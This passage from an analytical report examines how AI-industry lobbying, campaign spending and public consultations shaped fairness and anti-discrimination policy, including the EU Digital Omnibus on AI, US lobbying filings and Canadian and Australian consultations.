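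Black and colleagues' best examples concern the Online Harms Act, a bill on harmful internet content. A consultant for LinkedIn listed broad subjects such as industry, justice and privacy, and gave the details as "online harms, protection of minors and their data online". The entry would have looked the same whether LinkedIn wanted stricter protection for children or an exemption from it. Salesforce, a business software company, listed trade, government purchasing, law enforcement and access to information together without describing its discussions. Black and colleagues think such entries may be deliberately obscure. They may be right, but the rules also let a company with nothing to hide fill in the form this way.

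They also discuss the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the 2022 bill that would have made companies reduce biased output. By their account, large technology companies lobbied for voluntary, flexible rules and for a process that prioritized industry. The lack of public trust in that process then contributed to the bill's delay and collapse. Privacy campaigners and other critics also opposed the bill, partly because they believed industry had captured it.

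This account is plausible but thinly supported. Black and colleagues cite a US government trade guide to the Canadian AI market as evidence of the companies' demands, rather than the companies' own submissions. They do not say whether any company objected to the duty on bias. They describe the outcome as a "win-win" for technology companies, which would have faced either an outdated law or a new one that failed to protect the public. If the bill's passage and its failure both count as victories for industry, neither outcome could have counted against the account.

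Their account also implies that the companies could have had an indirect influence without persuading anyone to delete the bias rules. They may have helped to produce a bill that had too few committed defenders when the parliamentary session ended.

### The United States: lobbying reports and campaign money

American lobbyists file a report every quarter. OpenAI's entire entry under the computer industry in the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Some lobbyists also name particular bills, but they do not have to say whether they support them.

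In the newest filings, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together reported spending about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

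Companies report a single quarterly total for all their lobbying, so the filings cannot show how much Meta spent on AI, let alone on rules about discrimination. Estimates of "AI lobbying" therefore depend heavily on the method. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts the 2025 total at a record $130 million. Black and colleagues give $150 million for the same year and attribute all of it to the campaign to override state AI laws.

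In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying filings for AI, data centres and self-driving vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists who reported working on these subjects in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The search misses anyone who wrote only "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres. It also counts a lobbyist who raised AI once the same as one who worked on it all year.

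By late September 2026, AI companies and key individuals had given more than $180 million to political groups connected to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The rest went to "dark money" groups, which do not have to name their donors.

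The donors disagree about regulation. OpenAI's president and some of its investors fund a network called Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, says it supports tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that for or against Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written a New York bill on the safety of advanced AI.

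In the general election, however, the industry's super PACs lost their biggest bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By then the networks had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs.

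Election filings can also hide where money goes. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's investigation, reported that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### People who change sides

Companies also gain access by hiring people who used to work in government. Black and colleagues found that most of Google's own lobbyists in Canada had done so, including a former diplomat in Washington and a former chief of staff to the opposition whip. Canada bars ministers, members of parliament and senior officials from lobbying for five years after they leave office, but the ban does not cover many mid-level staff. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* reports that former US senator Richard Burr, who once chaired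 the Senate Intelligence Committee, works at a law firm that lobbies for OpenAI.

Lobbying reports do not cover all of this work. A former chairman of the US federal energy regulator now runs a consulting firm that represents data centre companies in discussions about the rules of a regional electricity market. Tanglis and O'Grady note that such discussions do not count as lobbying under the disclosure rules.

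People also move from industry into government. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, and the Ellison Institute of Technology each placed a senior member of staff in the British department responsible for AI policy. Faculty, a British AI company, also placed an employee there, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. In Canada, Black and colleagues report that Build Canada, a group funded by large companies, campaigned successfully to put 50 business leaders in government roles.

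Governments have a legitimate reason for such arrangements, since few civil servants know how to build an AI system. Companies may likewise hire former officials for their knowledge rather than their contacts. To connect Britain's 38 job moves to fairness policy, a researcher would need to know which of these people had worked on it and whether they were already discussing a new job at the time. For example, an official who bought military equipment and then joined a chipmaker would count toward the total despite having had no say over bias testing.

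### Spending rose whether rules were getting stronger or weaker

If more lobbying led directly to weaker fairness commitments, the two should move together. In the United States they did not. Tanglis and O’Grady counted 1,332 AI lobbyists in 2022, and the number grew fastest while the government was adding protections:

| Year | AI lobbyists | Rise on previous year | Federal fairness policy |
|---|---|---|---|
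| 2023 | 2,210 | 66% | Biden's order includes equity and civil rights |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 40% | Agencies must compare results across groups |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 15% | Trump revokes the order, and the comparisons go |

The EU's record is similar. The digital industry's declared lobbying spending rose between 2021 and 2023, while the EU adopted two major laws on online platforms and negotiated the AI Act. It rose again after 2023, as the Commission turned towards loosening its digital rules.

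The most likely explanation is that companies spend more when a government is about to make decisions that affect them, whichever way it is leaning. POGO linked the latest American increase to bipartisan criticism of AI and the prospect of regulation. At least 99 AI-related bills were before Congress at the time, and about half aimed to reduce AI's harms. Lobbying may still have influenced policy after a delay, or had more influence on the Trump administration because its officials already agreed with the companies. But the totals are not enough to tell whether either happened or lobbying had no influence at all.

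### Why business dominates the meetings

Business accounts for most recorded contact wherever researchers have counted it:

| Contacts counted | Business share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| British ministers' meetings on data centres, July 2024 to June 2026 | 84% | Spotlight on Corruption |
| Meetings with EU commissioners' staff on all subjects, 2025 | 69% | LobbyControl |
| Attendance at EU workshops on simplifying digital law | 83% | LobbyControl |
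| Links between US lobbyists and clients on AI issues, 2025 | 82% | Tanglis and O’Grady |

These measures are too different to rank, but they suggest that the British figure is not unusual. The pattern also appears outside AI. Two banks, HSBC and Barclays, met Treasury ministers more often than all civil society, consumer and public interest groups combined, according to Spotlight on Corruption.

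Officials often need to meet companies. A minister planning data centres has to know how much electricity they use and how soon a company could build one, and the companies have the best information. This explains why ministers met so many businesses, but not why they met no environmental organisations or waited to meet community groups until after the decisions that affected them. Residents know things about local water supplies and roads that a developer may not mention.

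LobbyControl describes companies' growing access to the Commission as "both a cause, and a reflection, of the EU's agenda". The second claim is easier to defend, because a government that prioritises growth will invite more companies to meetings and may drop a fairness rule for the same reason, even if none of those companies asked it to.

A text can still include fairness when most of the people drafting it represent industry. SOMO reports that 37 of the 56 experts in the Commission's 2018 group on AI ethics represented the technology industry. That group still put fairness in its guidelines, but the guidelines were not binding, so industry may have influenced their legal force more than their wording.

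*Zoned Out* is strong evidence about who could speak to ministers about data centres, but it reveals very little about fairness. In February 2025, during the period the charity studied, the British government stopped its AI Security Institute from working on bias. Meetings about where to build data centres do not show that anyone lobbied for that decision.

### What better disclosure would reveal

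Spotlight on Corruption wants the British government to publish detailed monthly data on meetings with AI companies, especially meetings that involve special advisers. LobbyControl wants a legally binding EU register with penalties for false entries. According to The Queenslander's *‘Pay to play’* (2026), the independent Australian MP Monique Ryan is also pressing for more disclosure after a report on close ties between politicians and the data centre industry. These reforms would make records of meetings more complete, but the records could still omit what each company wanted.

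Germany's lobbying register is a better model because it publishes position papers that lobbyists send to the government. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) cites a paper from August 2025 in which Google gave the exact wording of an exception it wanted in EU data protection law. Researchers can compare such a request with the text a government adopts and check whether the request came before the decision.

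Records of this kind could help settle what happened in Britain. The case that industry influenced the decision would be much stronger if a developer had asked ministers, in a paper from late 2024, to take bias out of the institute's work. It would be weaker if every paper from those months concerned access to models and the use of AI in public services, and companies now under suspicion could cite the records in their defence. The records would still not cover phone calls and private dinners unless officials had to log those too.

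## Comparing what industry asked for with what governments adopted

When a company has put its requests in writing, a researcher can check each one against the policy the government later adopted. Political scientists use the term *preference attainment* for the share of an actor's requests that the policy satisfies. The method needs only public documents, so it works even when nobody will reveal what happened in a meeting. But a company can get what it asked for without having influenced anyone, so the method measures success rather than influence.

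### How to calculate preference attainment

A researcher lists everything an actor asked for as separate requests, scores each as granted, partly granted or refused, and divides the total points by the number of requests. It is important that the list starts from the requests and not from the changes in policy.

Counting the changes that match industry requests can overstate industry's influence on a law. Suppose a government changes its AI law in eight places, and campaigners find that industry had asked for seven of those changes. Officials had already settled on four of the seven before anyone lobbied for them, so lobbying could explain at most three. Industry's papers also contained 40 requests in total, and the government ignored the other 33.

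| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the changes did industry want? | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |
| What share of its requests did industry get? | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| What share did it get because it asked? | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |

In this invented example, preference attainment is 17.5 per cent. The 7.5 per cent figure is closer to influence because it excludes changes that would have happened without lobbying, but in real cases researchers seldom know how many changes to exclude.

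A low score does not prove that industry has little influence. Companies can pad their lists with requests they expect to lose. The score also ignores how much each request matters, so one of the seven changes might have removed the law's main duty while the 33 refusals concerned paperwork. If consumer groups made ten requests and won three small ones, they would score 30 per cent and appear more influential than industry. The measure also leaves out any rule that officials never proposed because they expected companies to object.

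### Eight changes in the EU's Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Two months later Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared eight of the proposed changes with passages from industry lobbying papers. Five of the changes concerned data protection and online tracking, and three concerned the AI Act.

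For seven of the eight changes, the two groups quote a technology company or trade association that wanted something similar. The exception is a looser rule on fully automated decisions, which they think resulted mainly from lobbying by insurance companies. The count is the same as in the invented case and has the same limitation, because the groups started from the changes and did not count the requests that the Commission refused.

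Some matches are also closer than others. Google asked for an exemption from cookie consent so that websites could measure their own audiences, and the Commission proposed one. Google also wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests to see the data held about them if answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access, a change the German government had lobbied for, so a strict researcher would not count it as a success for Google.

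Timing also complicates the comparison. All the lobbying papers on the AI Act that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote are replies to a Commission call for evidence, which ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and closed only five weeks before the Commission published its proposals. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) describes the call as a chance to comment on "a more targeted set of proposals". The Commission had therefore already chosen many of the subjects, and some companies may have been endorsing what they knew was coming. But the two groups also report that companies had campaigned to delay the AI Act for about a year, so some of these papers probably repeat older requests.

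### What the final law kept and refused

The Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, decide what to adopt. They signed the AI part of the package on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new law is Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It covers the three AI changes from the lobbying comparison and leaves the GDPR changes to a separate proposal.

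The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring and education, or as safety components of products such as medical devices.

| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed sensitive uses | From August 2026 | Start once standards or other support exist, with a final deadline | From 2 December 2027 |
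| Duties for AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | The same, with a longer transition | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems whose makers decide they are not high-risk | Makers must register them | No registration | Makers must register them on a simpler form |
| Sensitive personal data for finding bias | Makers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Makers and users of any AI, if necessary | Makers and users of any AI, if strictly necessary |
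| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, with no set level |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No change | Banned |

A company can decide that its system is not high-risk even though people use it in a sensitive area, for example because it only sorts job applications before a recruiter reads them. The registration rule requires the company to enter such a system in a public EU database, so outsiders can see who has claimed the exemption. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement to save companies money. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union kept it, and their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes registration as crucial for "public accountability".

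Parliament also added two bans to the Commission's text, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as their start date. No company quoted in the lobbying comparison asked for either ban. The law also gives the Commission's AI Office wider powers to supervise and inspect large AI providers, so it does more than deregulate.

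Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote seven requests on the AI Act, which are enough for a rough calculation. DigitalEurope, Dot Europe, CCIA and ITI are trade associations with large technology companies among their members.

| Request | Made by | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish registration and its databases | DigitalEurope | Partly | No |
| Stop registering systems that makers have exempted | Dot Europe | Yes | No |
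| Delay the act until at least 12 months after guidance or standards are ready | CCIA | Partly | Partly |
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards are ready | DigitalEurope | Partly | Partly |
| Pause the whole act | Meta | Partly | Partly |
| Allow sensitive data for bias checks on all AI | Google | Yes | Yes |
| Allow sensitive data for bias checks on all AI | ITI | Yes | Yes |

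Counting one point for a granted request and half a point for a partly granted one, industry scores 5 out of 7 (71 per cent) on the Commission's proposal and 3.5 (50 per cent) on the final law. Counting the simpler registration form as half a success would raise the final score to 64 per cent. Even 50 per cent is probably too high for industry as a whole, since the two groups chose these requests because they resembled the Commission's text.

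The lower score shows that the result depends on which version of a policy a researcher uses. In January 2026 the registration change looked like a clear win for industry, but by July it had failed. Companies had plenty of access to lawmakers in between. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had already counted 38 meetings between Meta and members of three right-wing and far-right groups in the new Parliament, compared with a single meeting with a far-right member in the previous one.

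Industry's biggest success was delaying the high-risk duties, one of which requires companies to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The EU has kept this requirement, but people who apply for a job or a university place must wait another 16 months for its protection.

Some people will wait much longer. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it after that date without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. A company with a finished product therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and avoid significant changes to its design.

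### Late standards as the reason for the delay

The official reason for postponing the high-risk duties is that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply, and some governments had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the duties. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

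This is a reasonable argument. The AI Act requires the maker of a hiring tool to deal with bias, but it does not specify how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without a standard, it has to guess what the law allows, and a wrong guess would hurt a small company more than it would hurt Google. Orrick, a law firm that advises companies, also reports that the problems with standards were part of the reason for the extension.

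Because the standards were late, some delay might well have come without any lobbying. Their lateness also gave lobbyists a good argument, which CCIA and DigitalEurope both used. Nobody can tell whether the delay is like the four changes in the invented case that were coming anyway or the three that industry won.

But late standards have no bearing on whether a company should register a system that it has exempted from the duties. They also do not explain why the EU chose this particular delay. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties could have started before the final deadline if the standards arrived early. The final law has fixed dates, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards are ready sooner. But the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, so DigitalEurope got less than it wanted.

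The EU could instead have started the duties on time and suspended fines for a year, or postponed only the duties that depended most on standards. The European Commission did not publish a comparison of such options. It did not do an impact assessment, its usual study of a proposal's alternatives and effects, because it considered the amendments technical and thought there were no options worth comparing. It did estimate that the amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million. A record of the options that officials rejected, and why, would have helped show whether lobbying made a difference.

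The Commission also expected the proposal to leave the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights unchanged, because the same systems would eventually have to meet the same requirements. This reasoning does not account for the people those systems assess before the requirements apply.

### Permission to use sensitive data to find bias

Google and ITI had their clearest success on the use of sensitive data, though it is hard to say whether this harmed fairness. EU law generally restricts the use of data about ethnicity, health, religion or sexuality. But a company that does not know its users' ethnicity can hardly check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently. The British government ran into this problem in both its benefits fraud model and its grant programme on fair AI.

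The AI Act of 2024 made an exception that lets companies developing high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias. Google asked the EU to extend the exception to all AI systems and models, arguing that this would help developers build "fair, representative, and trustworthy AI" and reduce discrimination. The final law does extend it. Lawmakers give the example of a tool that assesses applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from using public services. A city with such a tool may now, where strictly necessary, use data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether the tool rejects one group more often.

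Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl object that companies are using fairness as a pretext to collect more sensitive data. They cite research that found that statistical corrections for bias are often ineffective and cannot detect many kinds of discrimination. They also fear that the corrections make AI seem ethical and so encourage its spread.

Parliament and the Council addressed part of this objection by setting conditions. A company must show that it could not correct the bias with other data, such as anonymised or artificially generated records. It must limit who can see the sensitive data, not pass the data to anyone else, and delete it once the bias is corrected. The Commission had proposed allowing such use where "necessary", and the lawmakers restored "strictly necessary".

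The wider exception gives companies what they need to look for bias, but the EU law states that it creates no obligation to do so, so companies can choose not to use it. Makers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look, but for most of them that duty now starts in December 2027, while the permission is already available. The lawmakers wanted companies to be able to prepare.

A company that used this permission honestly would make its system fairer, and some campaigners against discrimination might have asked for the same change. Preference attainment measures only who got what they wanted, so it would count this change and the delay equally as wins for industry. A researcher also has to judge what each request would do.

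### The comments on America's AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received 10,068 comments and published them in April, three months before it released the plan. Researchers therefore had a dated record of what companies, campaigners and individuals had requested.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed these requests before the plan came out. They read 45 comments closely, including those of 16 large technology companies, and used a language model to classify the full set. The model assigned each comment to a type of organisation and to one or two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" (faster development and fewer rules) or "public interest AI" (rights and equal treatment). The two models they tried agreed on the type of organisation about 99 per cent of the time and on the outlook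 about 85 per cent.

Companies wanted American leadership, investment in computing and energy, light regulation and a federal law that would override state laws. They rarely mentioned algorithmic discrimination. Civil society groups emphasised equity, audits for bias and ways for people to seek redress.

The contrast is less clear-cut than it looks, because the 9,318 members of the "civil society" group include individuals, PepsiCo, government bodies and business associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce. The researchers also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of these called AI a "huckster scam", which offers no policy advice but expresses an opinion about a plan to promote AI.

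In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the comments with the finished plan. They used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to appear together into subjects. They checked which subjects appeared most often in each group's comments and in the plan. They concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals worried more about AI's effect on their lives, and the plan gives those worries less space.

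Overlap in vocabulary shows which commenters' subjects the plan covers, but not whether it adopts their requests. Anthropic asked the government to restrict exports of some AI models, while Meta opposed export controls on models that it makes freely available. Both companies wrote about exports and security, so a plan that discussed these subjects would overlap with both comments whichever company it favoured. A plan for developing AI will also naturally share more vocabulary with comments from AI developers than with one from an illustrator who fears for her livelihood.

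*AI in every home*, from the professional association IAPP, comes closer to comparing requests with adopted policy. It reviews about 755 comments from companies, non-profits, universities and other organisations, and sorts the plan's contents by whether they matched common requests.

| Result | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Many organisations asked, and the plan responded | Training in AI; data centres and energy; cooperation between government and business |
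| Many organisations asked, and the plan did not respond | Copyright; a federal privacy law; safeguards for high-risk uses |
| Few organisations made it a priority, but the White House did | Action against "woke AI" |

IAPP's analysis does not give figures for each request or separate companies from other organisations, so nobody can calculate industry's score from it. But the bottom row matters for fairness, because many organisations had praised NIST's guide to managing AI risks and wanted the government to continue it. This supports the view that the plan ordered diversity, equity and inclusion deleted from the guide because of ideology rather than industry pressure.

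Industry's requests could still weaken protection against discrimination without mentioning discrimination. A federal law that overrode state AI laws could remove Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination along with dozens of unrelated rules. A researcher who searched companies' comments for "fairness" or "bias" would find little and might wrongly conclude that the comments had no effect on either.

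### When companies disagree

A single score for "industry" assumes that companies want the same things. Carvão and colleagues found that they largely agreed on overriding state laws, but disagreed on much else:

| Question | One position | Another position |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government make developers test for security risks? | Anthropic: yes, if there is evidence of critical risks | Andreessen Horowitz, an investor: avoid rules based on speculative fears |
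| Should it restrict exports of AI models? | Anthropic: yes, for some models | Meta and Cloudflare: let freely available models spread |
| Should companies assess a system's impact on people? | IBM: yes, voluntarily, for high-risk systems | True Ventures, an investor: state requirements are a "gut punch to startups" |

Anthropic gets what it asked for if the government restricts exports, and Meta does if it doesn't, so a critic who looks only for a company that got its wish will always find one. A request that almost all companies shared is a more informative test. The best American example is the request to override state laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a version of it in July 2025.

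The disagreement over impact assessments matters most for fairness because these assessments are one of the main ways to discover that a system disadvantages a group. Neither IBM nor True Ventures supported requiring them. IBM accepted them as a voluntary practice, while True Ventures argued that state requirements would hold back startups. IBM's approach would produce more evidence about bias if companies followed it.

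The researchers see a broader pattern in which older companies that sell to businesses, such as IBM and Microsoft, tended to present trust and accountability as conditions for wider use of AI, while OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put more weight on speed. Investors were the most hostile to regulation, because the startups they fund have fewer lawyers to deal with it. A government that promised to listen to "industry" would still have to choose among these positions.

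### Consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia

It is harder to measure how closely policy matches what the public wants than what industry wants, because most people never send the government a request. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied consultations on AI in three countries, sorted the respondents into groups and looked for evidence that officials had used the comments. They left out Canada because it did not publish all the comments from its earlier consultations.

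| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Ethical and sustainable adoption |
| Comments analysed | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and business associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Largest group | Individuals | Individuals | Academics, 58% |

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that policymakers were "not really listening". None of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and far less than 1 per cent of each population replied. Respondents got little indication of what officials had done with their comments.

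The low turnout is a less serious problem than who takes part. 447 well-argued comments could cover most of the arguments that a million people would make. But Aaronson and Moreno point out that the few respondents tend to be people who already follow policy closely and know how to influence it. Officials who rely on such comments may never hear from people whose claims an automated system wrongly refused.

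Australia also shows how hard it is to prove that a government did not listen. The year after its consultation, the same department proposed its mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The timing does not prove that the comments caused the proposal, just as it would not prove that a lobbyist did, but it suggests that officials listened to at least some of the people who wanted regulation. The government did not drop the guardrails until December 2025, so a study that ended with the proposal would give supporters of regulation a much higher score than one that ended with the final plan.

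### What Canadians wrote and what the summary kept

Canada held a 30-day consultation in 2025 before writing its national strategy, *AI for All*. More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 responses to its 26 questions. The industry department used language models, with human checks, to sort the responses into themes. The summary it published in February 2026 listed the themes but not how many respondents had raised each one.

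The technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing figures in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. It built lists of words for different themes and counted the entries that contained them. Economic benefits appeared in 35.6 per cent of entries and harms in 34.6 per cent. Among narrower themes, ethical harms appeared in 32 per cent of entries and productivity in only 21 per cent, although the government had listed AI adoption as the second major theme in the online responses.

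A keyword count does not measure what people thought about these subjects. BetaKit's list for ethical harms included "ethical" and "privacy", so it would count a company that boasted of its ethical AI as well as a person who feared losing privacy. The same entry can also count towards both benefits and harms. The near-tie therefore shows only that both subjects came up about equally often, not that Canadians were evenly divided.

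The questions probably affected the result too. The government asked how to attract investment, increase adoption and help Canadian AI companies grow, as well as how to build public trust. The campaign group OpenMedia complained in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the government had asked "almost nothing" about harms and risks. If OpenMedia is right, many people raised harms without being asked, and the 34.6 per cent may understate how much respondents cared about them.

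*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) tested whether the government's summaries reflected what people had written. It compared the English responses on two of the consultation's eight topics, education and public trust, with the six-sentence official summary of each. Software converted every response and summary sentence into numbers, giving texts with similar meanings similar numbers. Each response's score was its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary.

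To judge the scores, Mahajan replaced the official summary with six responses picked at random, and repeated this 2,000 times:

| Topic | Average score, official summary | Average score, random responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 0.514 | 0.565 | −9.1% |
| Safe AI and public trust | 0.533 | 0.579 | −8.0% |

Both official summaries did worse than the random picks. Part of the gap may come from style, because citizens' comments probably sound more like each other than like a civil servant's writing. Random comments would also make a poor policy document, as Mahajan accepts. But a good summary ought to cover more of what citizens said than the comments of six people chosen at random.

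Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9 per cent of respondents on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. Mahajan counted a response as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16 per cent of scores fall that low in any bell-shaped distribution, so even a perfectly fair summary could produce almost the same percentages.

The software sorted the responses into groups with similar content, and the share that counted as excluded varied widely between them. It was 88 per cent in the group that distrusted technology and its oversight, and 79 per cent in the group that criticised how schools use technology. No responses counted as excluded in the groups that wrote about skills for the digital economy or building public trust in AI. The summary did cover some critics, though, including nearly everyone in a group sceptical about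 AI in education. Half the people who wanted trust to come through transparency and regulation counted as excluded, although many governments claim to share that aim.

An official who read only the two summaries would have learned little about the people most opposed to AI, so those people's requests could have failed even if no company had lobbied against them. Officials could have read beyond the summaries, because the government also published the responses themselves. BetaKit reported that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, promised before the strategy appeared that regulation would be "airtight" on bias, racism and hate.

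## How lobbying changes officials' choices: theory, interviews and experiments

Preference attainment can show that a company got what it asked for, but not why an official granted it. Social scientists have proposed several explanations, from the money at stake to the jobs officials hope to get later. Experiments support some of these explanations, while others rest on interviews or little more than plausibility.

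Critics call industry influence *regulatory capture* when policy steadily serves the regulated industry instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues require that a captured policy go against the public interest and result from industry's influence on policymakers. By that standard, the American budget office could have harmed the public by dropping its comparisons between demographic groups, but it was not necessarily captured, because there is little sign that companies asked for the change.

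### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Lobbying mostly happens in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had observed it. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

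| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and shaping the research that officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
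| Media capture | Sponsoring or shaping news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, invitations to speak | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much policy it changed. Donations might rarely be used but decide the outcome when they are, for example, while agenda-setting might happen constantly and have little effect. Many of the interviewees also worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention, so they see industry's methods closely but also have a reason to resent them.

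Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. But they spoke a year before Trump's second term, and when Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, interviewees named preventing harm in 15 interviews and fairness or equity in only three. The interviews were also about general-purpose AI, while most fairness rules cover hiring tools and fraud models.

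### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The oldest explanation is economic. A rule can be good for a country as a whole and still fail if its costs fall on a few companies while its benefits are spread over millions of people. Suppose a government proposes that every seller of hiring software must test it for bias:

| | Software companies | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number affected | 20 | 10 million |
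| Effect on each, per year | £2 million cost | £10 gain |
| Total, per year | £40 million cost | £100 million gain |

In this invented case, the rule would leave the country £60 million better off each year. But a single company could pay for a £1 million campaign against it and still expect to gain, if the campaign had more than a 50 per cent chance of saving that company £2 million. No applicant would spend an afternoon writing to a minister for £10. The applicants could match the companies' budget by giving 10 pence each, but each can leave it to the others.

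The £10 is an average, and discrimination can cost a few people far more. The rule might save one applicant in 1,000 from a wrongful rejection that costs £10,000. Those 10,000 people would have good reason to fight for the rule if they knew who they were. But unlike a factory's neighbours, who can smell the smoke, they can't easily detect the harm, because nobody tells rejected applicants that the software underrated them.

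Polls are consistent with this account, since they find wide support for regulation, yet little law has resulted. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65 per cent of American voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that citizens in six countries were much less enthusiastic about deregulation than their governments. However, answering a poll takes little effort, and neither poll shows how many people would vote or donate on the issue.

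The theory's main weakness is that it cannot explain why policy changes. Bias tests were as expensive for companies in 2023, when several governments promised them, as in 2025, when governments dropped them. The theory also overstates how hard it is to pass fairness rules. Colorado, Illinois and the EU passed some, partly because unions and charities employ people to speak for those who would never write to a minister themselves.

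The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article made capture theory famous, was more concerned about established companies that want regulation because it keeps out new competitors. Fairness rules could have this effect, since a yearly audit is a smaller burden for Google than for a startup. But most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about rules being too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three thought such barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars.

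People who agree that capture is a danger disagree about what to do. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may enable capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator, and adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professions threatened by AI could pressure such a regulator too. But without a regulator, companies would have just as much money at stake and could spend to influence legislators or private auditors instead. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought auditors and standards bodies were also vulnerable to capture.

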